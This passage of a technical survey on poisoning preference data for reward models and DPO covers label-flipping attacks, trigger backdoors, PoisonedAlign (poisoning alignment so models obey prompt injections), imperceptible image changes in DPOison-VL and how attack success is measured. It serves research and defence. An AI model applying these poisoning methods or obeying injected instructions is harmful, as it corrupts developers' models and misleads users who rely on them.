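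A reward model that ignored context would be safe from triggers, but it would also ignore legitimate requests. Pitis and colleagues gave reward models an instruction saying that the user wanted examples of bad answers and that poor responses should score higher. Without it, UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, agreed with 77.1% of the human votes in a set of chatbot comparisons. With it, UltraRM still agreed with 71.9%, although a model that followed the instruction should have agreed with far fewer than half.

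A reversed preference is a backdoor, rather than a legitimate change, if honest annotators who saw the whole prompt would not reverse their own preference. The definition of the trigger goal therefore requires that they prefer y⁺ with or without the trigger. A meaningless word gives them no reason to change their preference. Sanderson and colleagues' trigger is harder to classify because it is a sentence asking for an honest answer. It could reasonably lead an annotator to prefer a blunt reply to a tactful one, but not to prefer help with a violent crime to a refusal.

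## Making the reward model worse everywhere

An attacker with a degradation goal wants the reward model to judge badly everywhere, rather than to promote a brand or protect a trigger. For example, a company might want to do this to a competitor's reward model. The closest goal in an attack on a fixed ranking is the ordering goal.

### What "everywhere" means for a function

A list of 100 items has 4,950 pairs, and Kendall's tau counts them all. A reward model can compare any two responses to any prompt, so nobody can check every pair, and errors on random strings of letters harm no one. The degradation goal therefore needs a stated distribution Q of prompts and response pairs. If y⁺ is the response that honest annotators prefer, the reward model's accuracy on Q is

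Acc = the chance that r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻), for x, y⁺ and y⁻ drawn from Q

The attacker wants to push Acc as far as possible below that of a reward model trained on clean data. If Q gives every pair on a fixed list the same weight and no scores tie, Kendall's tau between the fitted order and the true one is 2 · Acc − 1, so the ordering goal is a special case of this one.

Because Acc is an average, it doesn't show which prompts an attack affected. An attack that cuts accuracy from 75% to 25% on a tenth of prompts lowers Acc by 5 points, and so does one that cuts accuracy by 5 points on every prompt. Only the second attack makes the reward model worse everywhere, so a test of this goal should also report accuracy for each kind of prompt.

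A reward model with 50% accuracy is no better than chance. Below 50%, it usually scores the worse response higher, and a policy trained with it may learn to answer badly. Ma and colleagues came close to that kind of reversal in their ranking simulations.

### Why random flips can leave a ranking in order

The crudest attack flips each label with some probability e, below one half. The formula for flipping labels on a common topic then applies to every comparison, and an honest win rate of p becomes

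p′ = e + (1 − 2e) · p

The win rate stays on the same side of one half, but its distance from one half is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With e = 0.2, an item whose reward is 1 higher than another's wins 64% of their comparisons instead of 73%. The fitted reward gap shrinks from 1 to 0.57, but the item still ranks higher.

The same holds for a longer list if every pair is compared equally often and the data are unlimited. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves that the Bradley–Terry order then matches the Borda count, so the order depends only on average win rates. Random flips turn each average win rate b into e + (1 − 2e) · b. This is the same increasing function for every item, so the order doesn't change.

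*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward function puts all responses in the right order, its optimal policy still beats the reference policy on the true reward. The improvement may be smaller when the margins between rewards are smaller. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1 multiplies the odds of the better response by about 22,000, and a margin of 0.57 by about 300. Best-of-N sampling is unaffected because it depends only on the order.

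Some careless voting has the same effect as flipping labels at random. Nishimori and colleagues also show that errors that depend only on which response is listed first affect training in the same way as uniform errors at the average rate. Suppose a bot supplies 20% of the comparisons and always picks the response listed first. If the survey orders responses at random, the bot is wrong half the time, which is equivalent to flipping 10% of all the labels.

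### Where random flips do change the order

With few comparisons, chance matters more. If one item leads another by 1 and they are compared five times, the better item loses most of the comparisons 12% of the time. At e = 0.2, this rises to 25%. For two closely matched items, finding the order with the same confidence takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons, or 2.8 times as many at e = 0.2 and 25 times as many at e = 0.4.

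When some pairs are compared more often than others, random flips can produce a wrong order even with unlimited data, because they shrink large gaps more than small ones. At a flip probability of e = 0.2, a gap of 1.5 shrinks to 0.8 and a gap of 4 shrinks to 1.3. No gap between two directly compared items can exceed ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. Suppose A leads C by 4, B leads D by 1.5 and D leads C by 1.5, and no other pairs are compared. A should rank 1 above B. After the flips, A is only 1.3 above C while B is 1.6 above it, so B ranks first.

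When more pairs are compared, the compressed gaps usually contradict one another, so the fitted rewards cannot match them all. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley–Terry fitting weights each pair's error by how often that pair appears in the data. The pairs compared most often therefore have the most influence on the fitted rewards.

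Shared features can cause the same problem in a reward model. Suppose a model trained on honest comparisons gives harmlessness a weight of 4 and accuracy and clarity 1.5 each, and each comparison involves only one of these qualities. A harmless response then outscores a harmful one that is more accurate and clearer, by 4 to 3. After random flips at e = 0.2, the harmless response loses by 1.3 to 1.6. Random flips weaken the strongest preferences most, so they can change how a reward model weighs one quality against another. Honest comparisons in which the qualities conflict would counteract this.

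### Reward models trained on noisy labels

In experiments, randomly flipping labels shrinks a reward model's margins much faster than it reduces its accuracy. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) flipped up to half of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The average margin halved at about 16% flipped labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. For a gap of 1, the two-item formula predicts about 24%, which is between the two measured values. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points.

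Wu also used the corrupted reward models for best-of-N sampling with up to 64 answers per prompt. A reward model trained on the clean labels scored the selected answers, so the results measure agreement with that model rather than with people. As the share of flipped labels rose, the gain over picking an answer at random shrank, and it vanished at 50%. Smaller margins alone would not have caused this, so the flips must also have changed the order of many answers. But every corrupted reward model gave its own selections higher scores as N grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

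*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, after replacing some labels with random ones. A random label is right half the time, so randomising 50% of the labels flips about 25% of them.

| Labels randomised | Equivalent share flipped | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% |
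| 100% | 50% | 53.2% |

Accuracy on safety questions was still 74% with three-quarters of the labels randomised, but accuracy on difficult chat and reasoning questions fell more.

Older experiments had suggested similar tolerance. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets, and their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. This is less robust than it sounds, because if the peak is 70%, random guessing would keep 71% of it. They also found that, as the formula for random flips would suggest, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% instead of reversing.

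Policies follow a similar curve. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a small language model with DPO and measured how often its answers beat those of its starting model. Below 30% noise, each additional 10 points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the drop could be 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the time at 45% noise, but not at 50%.

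Gao and colleagues put the usual noise rate in real preference labels at 20% to 40%, before any attack. Random flips correct some of these mistakes. If 30% of labels are already wrong, flipping 20% of all labels at random raises the error rate only to 38%, and reaching 45% requires flipping 37.5%.

### When the errors follow a pattern

The flip formula applies separately to each kind of pair. Even when the average flip rate is 10%, the rate for one kind of pair can be above one half, and the reward model may learn reversed preferences for that kind. Gao and colleagues tested three types of noise and found that they did similar harm at the same rate. This may be because, under all three, every pair was still more likely to be labeled correctly than incorrectly.

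Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tested errors that depend on the pair. They flipped pairs using a randomly initialised rule, not designed to do harm, based on the responses' lengths and a language model's probabilities for them. The table shows results for Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with DPO. Accuracy is measured for the model's implicit reward, and win rate is measured against its starting model, with another language model as judge.

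| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback: accuracy | UltraFeedback: win rate | HH_Golden: accuracy | HH_Golden: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.0% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 60.1% | 93.5% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 56.4% | 83.5% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 64.7% | 73.3% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 64.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

On HH_Golden, where the preferred responses are much better than the rejected ones, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 5 points but made the policy worse than the model it started from. On UltraFeedback, the win rate recovered with 30% of labels flipped, although accuracy kept falling. Results also varied among larger models with 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped: Llama-3.1-8B still beat its starting model 56% of the time, but Mistral-7B did so only 35% of the time.

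An attacker who chooses which labels to flip needs fewer flips than one who flips at random. Suppose honest annotators pick the better response in 75% of comparisons. Random flipping erases this preference only when it reaches 50% of all labels. Flipping only correct labels erases it at 25% of all labels and reverses it beyond that. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) found the same ratio in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, when they used DPO to make Mistral-7B more harmful without a trigger. Flipping a chosen 25% of the labels did as much harm as flipping 50% at random.

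Pathmanathan and colleagues chose the pairs on which a clean model's preference was strongest. By contrast, when Wu flipped 30% of the labels, choosing the clearest pairs left most of the reward signal intact, while choosing the closest calls nearly destroyed it. Wu suggests that reward models learn disproportionately from close calls. The two results may not conflict directly, because Pathmanathan and colleagues measured how harmful a policy's answers were, whereas Wu measured a reward model's margins and accuracy.

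In a linear reward model, the summed feature differences between responses determine the weights. Flipping labels at random with probability e multiplies this sum by 1 − 2e on average, which shrinks it without changing its direction. An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can change the direction, but Yang and colleagues prove that the minimum number of flips grows in proportion to how strongly the clean data push the policy away from the attacker's target.

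### Why broad damage is hard to hide

Attackers with attribute or trigger goals can leave accuracy on ordinary comparisons almost unchanged. A degradation attack succeeds by lowering that accuracy, so a large drop will show up in the developer's tests if the test comparisons resemble Q. It also requires a lot of poisoned data, because the false labels have to outweigh the unpoisoned data on every kind of prompt. Pathmanathan and colleagues made a model noticeably more harmful by poisoning 0.5% of the data when they used a trigger, but had to poison 25% or more without one.

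Smaller attacks are easier to miss. Few developers would investigate the 0.9-point drop that Wu measured after flipping 10% of the labels. The attacker may also have flipped some of the test labels. If a reward model is right about 70% of pairs and 20% of the test labels are flipped at random, its measured accuracy is 62%, which developers could attribute to ordinary disagreement between annotators.

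The annotators themselves may not notice if their choices are reversed. Wu asked 50 people to choose between AI responses, then sometimes showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. The participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps.

### PoisonedAlign: weakening one general property

Prompt injection exploits language models that work with untrusted text. For example, a model asked to summarise product reviews might obey an instruction in one of them to call the product bad. *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced PoisonedAlign, an attack that adds comparisons favouring answers to the injected instruction over answers to the original task. The attacker wants the poisoned model to follow injected instructions more often than a clean model does, while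 performing about as well on standard benchmarks.

They added 100 poisoned comparisons to 1,000 from HH-RLHF, a poison rate of 9%, and trained four models with DPO. The injection score in the table is an average over 49 task pairings. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model completes the injected task correctly and doesn't do the original one. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | Injection score, clean → poisoned | MMLU, clean → poisoned |
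|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.27 → 0.39 | 46.2% → 46.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.39 → 0.66 | 63.4% → 63.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.22 → 0.54 | 50.8% → 51.0% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.40 → 0.51 | 26.4% → 25.9% |

The weakness extended to injection styles that were not in the poisoned data. Shao and colleagues also adapted RankPoison's label flips and Rando and Tramèr's secret word to the same purpose, but neither changed Llama-3's score by more than about 0.01.

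PoisonedAlign resembles a degradation attack because it has no named beneficiary, and anyone who later injects an instruction can exploit it. Shao and colleagues distinguish it from a backdoor because it has no fixed trigger. But its goal has the same form as a trigger goal in which the trigger is very broad, namely the presence of an injected instruction. Honest annotators would prefer the answer to the original task whether or not the prompt contains an injected instruction, and the attacker wants that preference to reverse only when the prompt contains one.

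Whether the attack counts as degradation depends on Q. The models' performance barely changed on benchmark questions, but they became much worse at doing what the user asked when prompts included untrusted web pages or emails. The attack avoids the usual conflict between broad damage and stealth because MMLU and similar benchmarks don't test resistance to injected instructions.

A developer who did test for it might still not suspect poisoning, since clean models often follow injected instructions too. Shao and colleagues tried BEAT, which looks for prompts that suddenly stop a model from refusing harmful requests. For the injection style used in the poisoned data, BEAT ranked an injected prompt as more suspicious than an ordinary one 99% of the time on the poisoned Llama-3 and 93% of the time on the original, so its alarms are weak evidence that anyone has tampered with the model.

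## The attacker's two-level optimisation problem

An attacker may want to promote an item, scramble a ranking, reward an attribute, plant a trigger or degrade a reward model. These are all versions of the same optimisation problem. The attacker changes the data, the victim fits a model to the changed data, and the attacker's success depends on how that model behaves. The problem is called two-level, or bilevel, because the attacker's optimisation contains the victim's.

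### One template for five goals

Let r₀ be the reward model that the victim would fit to the clean data, and r̂ the one the victim fits to the changed data. The attacker has to

choose changes that cost at most K and maximise J, the average of g(r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′)) over cases (x, y, y′) drawn from Q

on two conditions:

r̂ minimises the victim's training loss on the changed data

r̂ drifts from r₀ by at most δ on ordinary inputs

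K is the budget, usually counted in flipped or injected comparisons. Q is the distribution of cases the attacker cares about, and y is the response the attacker wants to win in each case. The function g turns a margin into a degree of success. The simplest choice is a step function that equals 1 when y wins and 0 when it loses, which makes J the share of cases the attacker wins. Drift could be the share of ordinary response pairs that r̂ and r₀ rank differently, so a smaller δ means a stealthier attack.

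In the table, m is the margin, and the attacker wants the option named first to win.

| Goal | Cases in Q | g(m) | J | Where the drift limit applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Every pair on the list, the truly worse item first | 1 if m > 0 | (1 − Kendall's tau) / 2 | Nowhere |
| Promotion | The chosen item or response, then a rival | 1 if m ≥ 0 | F, the share of rivals it matches or beats | Pairs without the chosen option |
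| Attribute | Any prompt, the response with more of the attribute first | 1 if m > 0 | A | Pairs with equal amounts of the attribute |
| Trigger | Prompts with the trigger, the worse response first | 1 if m > 0 | 1 − accuracy on triggered prompts | Prompts without the trigger |
| Degradation | Any prompt, the worse response first | 1 if m > 0 | 1 − accuracy | Nowhere |

With a step function, the goals differ only in Q and the drift limit. The ordering and degradation goals have no drift limit because the attacker wants drift on ordinary inputs. For a trigger goal, the same pair of responses can appear both in Q and among the ordinary inputs because the prompts differ. A fixed ranking has no prompts, so the attacker would have to both reverse and preserve the same pair.

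The condition on the training loss makes the problem hard because, to find J for a given set of changes, the attacker has to predict the fitted model, in principle by training it. Ma and colleagues' leader–follower game for rankings avoids this by using scores from the clean votes, but the attacker then loses most of the ability to anticipate how the changes will affect the fitted model.

### What changes when the victim learns a function

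An attacker who targets a ranking and knows the votes and the ranking method can calculate J exactly for any change. With a reward model, J is an average over too many inputs to list, so the attacker has to estimate it from a sample, as Wu and colleagues do for F.

The form of the reward model also rules out some goals, however large the budget. Each item on a list has its own score, so any order the attacker wants matches some set of scores. A linear reward model, however, applies the same weights to every response. Suppose its only features are whether a response mentions a brand and whether it is long, and the attacker wants a mention to raise the reward of short responses but lower the reward of long ones. A mention adds the same weight in both cases, so no data could produce this reward function. Kusaka and colleagues therefore allow only target policies that are optimal under some reward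 function the victim's model can represent.

A third difference is that several reward models may fit the same data equally well. A linear reward model with fixed features has at most one best fit if the response pairs in the data differ in enough ways to determine every margin. When the victim also trains the language model that supplies the features, many combinations of features and weights can fit equally well. The starting point and the training algorithm then determine which one the victim gets.

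For this case, Kusaka and colleagues require only that the target reward function be among the best fits. The resulting minimum cost is useful to a defender because no attack with a lower cost can reach the target. An attack at that cost may still fail, however, because the victim's training may produce a different best fit.

### The policy as a third level

In RLHF, the victim then trains a policy against r̂, which adds a third level. An attacker who cares about behaviour wants to raise the chance that the policy produces y, so g has to measure that chance.

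When β = 0.1, raising a response's margin over its alternatives by 0.5 multiplies its odds under the optimal policy by e^(0.5/0.1), or about 148. This raises the frequency of a response with even odds to 99.3%, but raises that of a one-in-a-million response to only about one in 6,700, so most users would still never see it.

If the policy chooses between only two responses, and the reference policy gives y odds of o, then

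g(m) = σ(m/β + ln o)

This function is a smooth step that reaches one half when m = −β · ln o. With β = 0.1, the margin at that point is 0 if the reference odds are even, but about 1.4 if they are one in a million. An attack can therefore make the reward model score y higher, which counts as success in the table, and still leave y rare in the policy's answers.

PPO may never reinforce such a rare response, because the policy may never produce it during training. If the policy answered each of the 42,500 prompts in Rando and Tramèr's dataset once, a one-in-a-million response would have only about a 4% chance of appearing.

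DPO fits the policy directly to the comparisons, so the attacker's problem has two levels again. RLHF and DPO in theory have the same optimal policy, and Kusaka and colleagues' analysis covers both.

### When different labels give the same reward

Kusaka and colleagues removed the victim's optimisation from one version of the problem. In that version, the features are fixed and the attacker can only flip labels. The attacker already has a target reward function and wants to reach it with as few flips as possible.

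For comparison i, let dᵢ be the features of the first response minus those of the second, and let θᵢ be the share of annotators who preferred the first. The Bradley–Terry loss is

L(w) = −Σ [ θᵢ · log σ(w · dᵢ) + (1 − θᵢ) · log σ(−w · dᵢ) ]

At the best fit, the slope of the loss is zero in every direction, which gives

Σ θᵢ · dᵢ = Σ σ(w · dᵢ) · dᵢ

The labels appear only on the left-hand side of the equation. The right-hand side depends on the weights and on the responses, which the attacker can't change. The loss is also convex (bowl-shaped), so any w that satisfies the equation is a best fit. Two sets of labels with the same feature-weighted sum therefore give the same reward function.

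Suppose the only feature is length, in hundreds of tokens, and the data contain six comparisons. The shorter answer won four, with length differences of 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the longer answer won two, each with a difference of 2. If dᵢ is the longer answer's length minus the shorter one's, the weighted sum is 2 + 2 = 4, and the best-fitting weight is −0.28, a preference for short answers.

An attacker flips the comparisons with gaps of 1, 1 and 2. The sum rises to 8, and the weight becomes +0.28. Flipping only the comparison with a gap of 4 also raises the sum to 8 and gives the same weight. Each response therefore gets the same score from both poisoned reward models, even though the second attack needs one flip instead of three.

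With many features, the sums have to agree on all of them. Let ζᵢ be the change in θᵢ. The attacker's problem becomes

minimise Σ |ζᵢ|

subject to Σ ζᵢ · dᵢ = the change in the sum that the target requires, with every θᵢ + ζᵢ between 0 and 1

The problem no longer contains the victim's training loss. It is now convex with linear constraints, so standard software can find its global minimum. The method works best when there are many more comparisons than features. With N comparisons and n features, there are at least N − n independent ways to change the labels without affecting the reward. For LLaMA-2-7B and the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF, there are more than 156,000 such ways.

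This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' statement that choosing flips is NP-hard in general, because Kusaka and colleagues let θᵢ take fractional values, as if the attacker could change 30% of a label. Most datasets have one label per comparison, so the attacker must round the solution, and the rounded labels no longer reproduce the target exactly. In simulations with one label per comparison and enough data, the resulting error was about a tenth of the attack's effect.

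The method also leaves the choice of target to the attacker. Many different reward functions would satisfy an attacker who wants longer answers, and some may take far fewer flips than the one the attacker picked.

Kusaka and colleagues tested their method on RankPoison, the attack that lengthens answers by flipping 5% of the labels. They trained whole models with DPO, so the features could change during training, although the theory assumes they are fixed. The last column shows how much longer the answers were than those of a model trained on clean data.

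| Dataset | Model | Flips saved | Increase in length, all flips → fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% → 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7B | 10.6% | 29% → 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13B | 8.2% | 25% → 37% |
| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% → 27% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7B | 29.8% | 108% → 87% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-13B | 20.0% | 163% → 127% |

As the theory predicts, the savings are larger on HH-RLHF, which has more than twice as many comparisons, and smaller for models with more features. But on HH-RLHF the attack also became weaker, and for Phi-3.5-mini it lost half its effect while saving 30% of the flips. Kusaka and colleagues did not run RankPoison with the same reduced number of flips, so simply dropping some flips might have worked as well.

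In the worst case, a victim that can learn new features is much easier to attack. A sufficiently flexible language model might learn to represent each response by a single number, its target reward. The attacker would then have to match one sum instead of thousands. Kusaka and colleagues consider this too pessimistic in practice, because such a representation may not exist and training may not find it.

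### Item ranking as a special case

In an item ranking, dᵢ has a 1 in the first item's slot, a −1 in the second's and zeros elsewhere. The feature-weighted sum then gives each item's win total, minus a constant that flips can't change. The scores therefore depend only on the win totals, so an attacker can see directly which flips are wasted.

Suppose A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Reversing all three results leaves every item with the same number of wins, so the three reversals achieve nothing. An attacker who wants to move a win from C to A could reverse a win by C over B and a win by B over A, but reversing one win by C over A has the same effect.

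Once the attacker has chosen the win totals, finding the fewest flips that produce them is a minimum-cost flow problem, like moving goods through a network at the lowest cost. Here, each flip moves a win from one item in a comparison to the other. When all the quantities are whole numbers, there is always a best solution in whole numbers, so the attacker doesn't need to round. Finding the fewest flips that produce a given set of scores is therefore easy for a ranking, although it is NP-hard in general for a reward model with shared features. Choosing which win totals to aim for is a separate problem.

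### Adding comparisons to reach a target policy

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* reverses the template by making success a constraint. The attacker looks for the smallest number of added comparisons that brings the victim's policy within a distance ε of a target policy.

The analysis assumes that the attacker knows the data and the training method and can write two responses with any chosen difference in features. It also assumes that rewards are linear in fixed features. If training includes a KL penalty, the target and reference policies must both be log-linear, meaning that the log-odds between two responses are a weighted sum of their feature differences. Without the penalty, the optimal policy always picks the highest-scoring response, so the attacker can only aim for a policy that gives one fixed response to each prompt.

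The simplest case has no honest data, and the victim adds a penalty of (λ/2) · |w|² to keep the weights small. Each added comparison pulls the weights in the direction of its feature difference d, with strength σ(−w · d), and the fit settles where these pulls balance the penalty. If t = w · d is the margin that the target weights w give an added comparison, then

λ · |w|² = the sum of t / (1 + e^t) over the added comparisons

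The quantity t / (1 + e^t) reaches its maximum of 0.278 at a margin of about 1.28. Comparisons with smaller margins contribute less because the responses barely differ in the direction of w, and those with larger margins contribute less because the model already predicts them confidently. The attacker therefore needs at least λ · |w|² / 0.278 comparisons, which is 15 when λ = 1 and |w| = 2.

The paper's constructions reach their targets by repeating the same feature difference many times. This works in a proof, but identical comparisons would be easy to detect in a real dataset.

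Honest data make the results much less precise. For single responses and target weights of length 1, the upper bound for RLHF guarantees success with about seven added comparisons for every honest one. It is this high because the proof allows for every honest comparison opposing the target as strongly as possible. Yang and colleagues cite the paper as showing that an attacker needs a number of comparisons proportional to the size of the original dataset, but an upper bound shows only that a given number is sufficient. The lower bound, for DPO, falls by one with each honest comparison, so for a large dataset it is negative and does not rule out an attack of any size.

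The paper also concludes that DPO becomes harder to attack relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference policy. Experiments with triggers suggest that DPO is easier to attack, though they used different models. Pathmanathan and colleagues made a DPO-trained model noticeably more harmful by poisoning 0.5% of the data, while Rando and Tramèr needed about 5% with PPO. The theory assumes that RLHF finds the exact optimal policy for the poisoned reward, which PPO does not. It also adds a penalty to DPO for moving away from the reference weights, which the standard DPO loss does not include.

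### Cancelling the pull of the clean data

Yang and colleagues eliminate the victim's optimisation from DPO for an attacker who can only flip labels, assuming a log-linear policy. Let d be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one, and z the policy's implied margin. Each comparison contributes −β · σ(−z) · d to the gradient of the loss, or +β · σ(z) · d if its label is flipped. Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, a flip changes the gradient by exactly β · d, whatever the policy's current weights.

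Let G be the gradient of the clean loss at the target policy. Training on the flipped data ends at the target only if the flips cancel G. When every feature vector has norm at most 1, each flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least |G| / (2β) flips. With β = 0.1 and |G| = 20, the attacker needs at least 100 flips.

G also depends on β, so this formula does not show that a small β protects the victim. Each clean comparison's contribution to G includes a factor of β, which cancels. Only the part of G that comes from a penalty on moving away from the reference weights lacks this factor. A small β also makes the optimal policy more sensitive to changes in reward.

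If the combined shift from K flips can't be as long as G, no attack with K flips can reach the target exactly. Yang and colleagues turn this into two impossibility certificates, one for each of two limits on the combined length:

b · √(K + μ · K · (K − 1)) and √K · ‖V‖

The first limit generalises the earlier one, which assumed flip vectors of length at most 1. The length of the longest flip vector is b, and μ is again the largest cosine similarity between any two flip vectors. V is the matrix with the flip vectors as its columns, and its spectral norm, ‖V‖, is the largest factor by which V can stretch a vector. If |G| exceeds either limit, the attack is impossible, whatever search method the attacker uses. If the attacker only needs to cancel G to within ε, |G| must exceed one of the limits by more than ε to rule out the attack.

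In a random sample of 401 Reddit comparisons, μ was 0.807. Under the first limit, ten flips could therefore shift the slope at most 9.1 times as far as the strongest single flip, which is close to the maximum of 10 times for any set of ten. For 401 comparisons that Yang and colleagues selected to be less alike, μ was 0.263 and the limit fell to 5.8 times.

Because μ depends on the most similar pair, one duplicate vector can make the first certificate useless. Suppose 100 flip vectors have length 1, two of them are identical, and the rest are at right angles to those two and to one another. For ten flips, the first certificate gives a limit of 10. The spectral norm is √2, so the second gives a limit of 4.5, much closer to the true maximum of 3.5.

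A certificate covers only one target policy, and a defender doesn't know which one the attacker wants. An attacker with an attribute goal would accept any policy that favours the attribute, so the defender would have to rule out every such policy.

Yang and colleagues chose a hidden set of flips, calculated the target it would produce, and tested whether their algorithms could recover the set. Every target was therefore reachable, so the experiments don't measure how often attacks are possible. In one test on 50 real comparisons, both algorithms found all seven flips. A quick greedy search did better on the less similar comparisons than on the random sample. So variety in the data limits what a given number of flips can do, but it also makes a working attack easier to find if one exists.

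For a neural network, the effect of a flip on the slope changes as the weights change. An attacker could still calculate the flip vectors at the target, but cancelling the slope there would not guarantee that training ends at that point. In RLHF, flips have a fixed effect on the loss of a linear reward model, but the policy still needs a further stage of training.

### Poisoned comparisons with correct labels

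Flipping a label changes only θᵢ in the weighted sum, whereas the attack in *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) changes only dᵢ. It targets vision-language models, which answer questions about images, by adding comparisons whose images contain changes too small for people to notice. These changes alter the features that the model computes. The text is unaltered and the preferred answer really is better, so a check of the labels would find nothing wrong. Items in a ranking can't be attacked this way, because an item's only feature is its identity.

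The attacker wants the trained model to give a particular wrong answer about unaltered images, such as calling a red traffic light green. In the template, Q contains images of red lights with "green" as the favoured answer, and g(m) is the margin itself. This goal resembles a trigger goal whose trigger is an ordinary subject.

Jian and Yang approximate DPO training by a single training step from the model's published starting weights, because simulating all of training for every possible change to the images would take far too much computation. They then look for changes that make this step favour the wrong answer. In this approximation, the clean data make the same contribution whatever the attacker does, so the attacker doesn't need to know them. But the attacker needs the starting weights, which limits the method to open-weight models and models closely related to them.

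They also prove a condition under which longer training reverses the average preference. Let c and p be the average pushes towards the wrong answer from the clean and poisoned comparisons at the start, and κ the push that reversal requires. If p is greater than κ and κ is greater than c, the condition holds when the number of poisoned comparisons per clean one exceeds

(κ − c) / (p − κ)

If the clean data push neither way and p is 50 times κ, about 2% is enough. The proof assumes plain gradient descent and a smooth loss, and κ depends on how sharply the loss curves, which is hard to know for a large model.

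The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. The middle columns show how often it gave the attacker's answer about new images.

| Wrong answer | Poison rate | No attack | Altered images | Flipped labels | Accuracy on the other class, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump is Biden | 2% | 0.0% | 79.8% | 83.8% | 86.0% |
| A red car is blue | 5% | 0.5% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 97.8% |
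| A red traffic light is green | 2% | 1.0% | 98.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

Altered images worked about as well as flipped labels. Random changes of the same maximum size succeeded at most 2.5% of the time, so the effect came from the specific changes chosen rather than from noise in the images.

The last column is weaker evidence of stealth than it looks. For the traffic-light task, it shows how often the model called green lights green, but "green" is also the answer the attacker wants for red lights. A model that called every traffic light green would score 100% on both measures. Scores on two general tests of answering questions about images barely changed, but those scores don't show how the model would describe an amber light.

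## Measuring whether the attack succeeded

An attacker can check whether an attack on a ranking worked by reading the new ranking. A reward model doesn't produce a ranking, so measuring an attack on it requires first choosing prompts and responses to test, and a poor choice can make a successful attack look like a failure.

### How the usual measures miss an attack

Kendall's tau and the number of places gained describe a finite list. A researcher can apply them to a reward model by having it score a fixed set of test responses, but the result covers only those responses. If none of the responses mentions Coca-Cola, a reward model that strongly favours praise for Coca-Cola can still put them all in the right order and get a tau of 1.

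Overall accuracy has a similar weakness because it averages over whatever prompts the test set contains. In the experiment by Rando and Tramèr, a secret word in the prompt cut the reward models' average accuracy from 75% to 44%. Suppose accuracy on all other prompts stays at 75%, and one test prompt in 1,000 contains the word. Overall accuracy is then

0.999 · 75% + 0.001 · 44% = 74.97%

which is a fall of only 0.03 points. With a test set of 2,200 comparisons, about the size they used, the standard error of the accuracy is 0.9 points, so nobody would notice. The fall would reach twice the standard error only in a test with nearly 8 million comparisons. But 100 comparisons that all contain the trigger would be plenty, because accuracy on them falls by 31 points and the standard error is about 5.

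### Defining what to measure

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate is an estimate, and that researchers should first define the quantity it estimates. Researchers have to specify what counts as success, which distribution the test prompts come from and what the attacker can do. The paper's examples are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, but poisoning experiments need the same definitions.

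One study reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another, but the first method had 392 attempts at each prompt and the second had one. A harmful answer that appears 1% of the time has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 392 attempts, so the two rates measured different things. The number of attempts also matters for poisoned policies. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that a few poisoned models showed the planted behaviour without the trigger in at most 0.02% of single answers. Counting a prompt as a failure if any of 32 answers showed the behaviour raised this to 0.7%.

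The test responses should resemble those the reward model will score during policy training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward model trained on responses from the policy with one trained on responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The model trained on the policy's responses was more accurate on responses from that policy (66% to 59%) but less accurate on UltraFeedback responses (63% to 76%). Someone who tested only on public data would have chosen the wrong reward model for training that policy.

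### A clean baseline and a separate measure of stealth

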